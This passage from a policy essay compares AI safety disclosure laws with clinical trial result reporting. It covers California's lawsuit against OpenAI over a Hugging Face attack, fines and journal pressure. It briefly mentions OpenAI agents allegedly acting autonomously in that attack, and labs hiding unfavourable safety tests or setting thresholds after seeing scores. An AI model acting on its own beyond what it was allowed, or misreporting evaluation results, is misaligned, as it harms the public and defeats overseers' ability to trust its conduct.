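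The laws are stronger than this comparison suggests. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more than a fine. Large companies often obey laws with small fines because their executives don't want a regulator to declare that they broke the law, particularly before a share sale. Some violations also bring no head start. Publishing an incomplete report may save a lab only a few days of work, so a $1 million fine may be enough to deter it.

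### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so a court will have to consider what OpenAI should have done to prevent it. Compliance with SB 53, by contrast, mostly depends on what a developer published and whether it followed its own framework.

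The suit shows two advantages that public law has over a deposit. The state could sue without OpenAI having agreed to a penalty beforehand, and it can use the court's powers to demand internal documents. The emails described by the New York Times could be important evidence, because warnings from staff would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. An arbitration panel would have seen such emails only if OpenAI had agreed to hand them over.

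The disadvantages are delay and uncertainty. The state sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. The penalty may also depend on how the court counts violations. In an unrelated case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson. The laws it used allowed at most $2,500 per violation, but the courts counted each of many thousands of communications separately.

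Private parties can also sue. Duball describes a class action accusing OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law in the same incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. They could not have sued for SB 53's civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek.

### What happened when clinical trials had to publish

The AI laws are too new to show whether small fines will make labs publish unwelcome results, but the US has had a similar law for medicine since 2007. It requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and, in most cases, to post the results within a year of completing the trial. Like AI labs, sponsors have a reason to withhold bad results, which can ruin a drug's prospects.

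Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) found that, of 13,327 trials the law probably covered, only 13% had posted results within a year and 38% had done so by September 2013. The government issued clearer and broader rules that took effect in 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due under those rules, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The two studies did not cover identical kinds of trial, but reporting had clearly improved and was still far from complete.

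A sponsor that ignores a formal notice for more than 30 days can be fined $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, or about $3.7 million a year. Without a notice, the limit is $10,000 in total. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. It seems never to have collected a fine. In the deterrence condition, *p* was therefore close to zero, so the size of *D* made little difference.

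Pressure from medical journals worked better. In 2005, before the law existed, leading journals began to refuse papers on trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% without any fines, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October. Researchers needed to publish in those journals, and an editor could check the registration in a minute.

Reminders also helped. Maruani and colleagues (2014) took 379 trials with missing results, randomly chose half, and emailed the people responsible about their legal duty. Six months later, 24% of those trials had posted results, compared with 14% of the others. Some sponsors had evidently neglected the duty rather than deliberately hidden results. DeVito and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-industry sponsors, perhaps because they had staff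 for the task. This is encouraging for AI, since the main labs are companies with large legal departments.

A published result may not answer the original question. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out outcomes they had promised to report or added new ones without saying so, and the problems were serious enough that the team wrote to the journal. The team could catch this only because the plans were public. A lab that chose its threshold after seeing the score would be doing the same thing, and the sealed test plan in the three-lab scheme would expose it.

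Trial registration also lets anyone look up when a trial's results are due and count the results that are missing. SB 53 does not require labs to register safety tests in advance. If a lab runs ten tests and describes only the seven that went well, outsiders may never learn about the other three. A public register of planned tests would fix this at little cost, with or without deposits. Large customers could enforce registration, as medical journals do for trials, by refusing to buy a model whose tests the lab had not registered. Losing a government contract could easily cost a lab more than $1 million.
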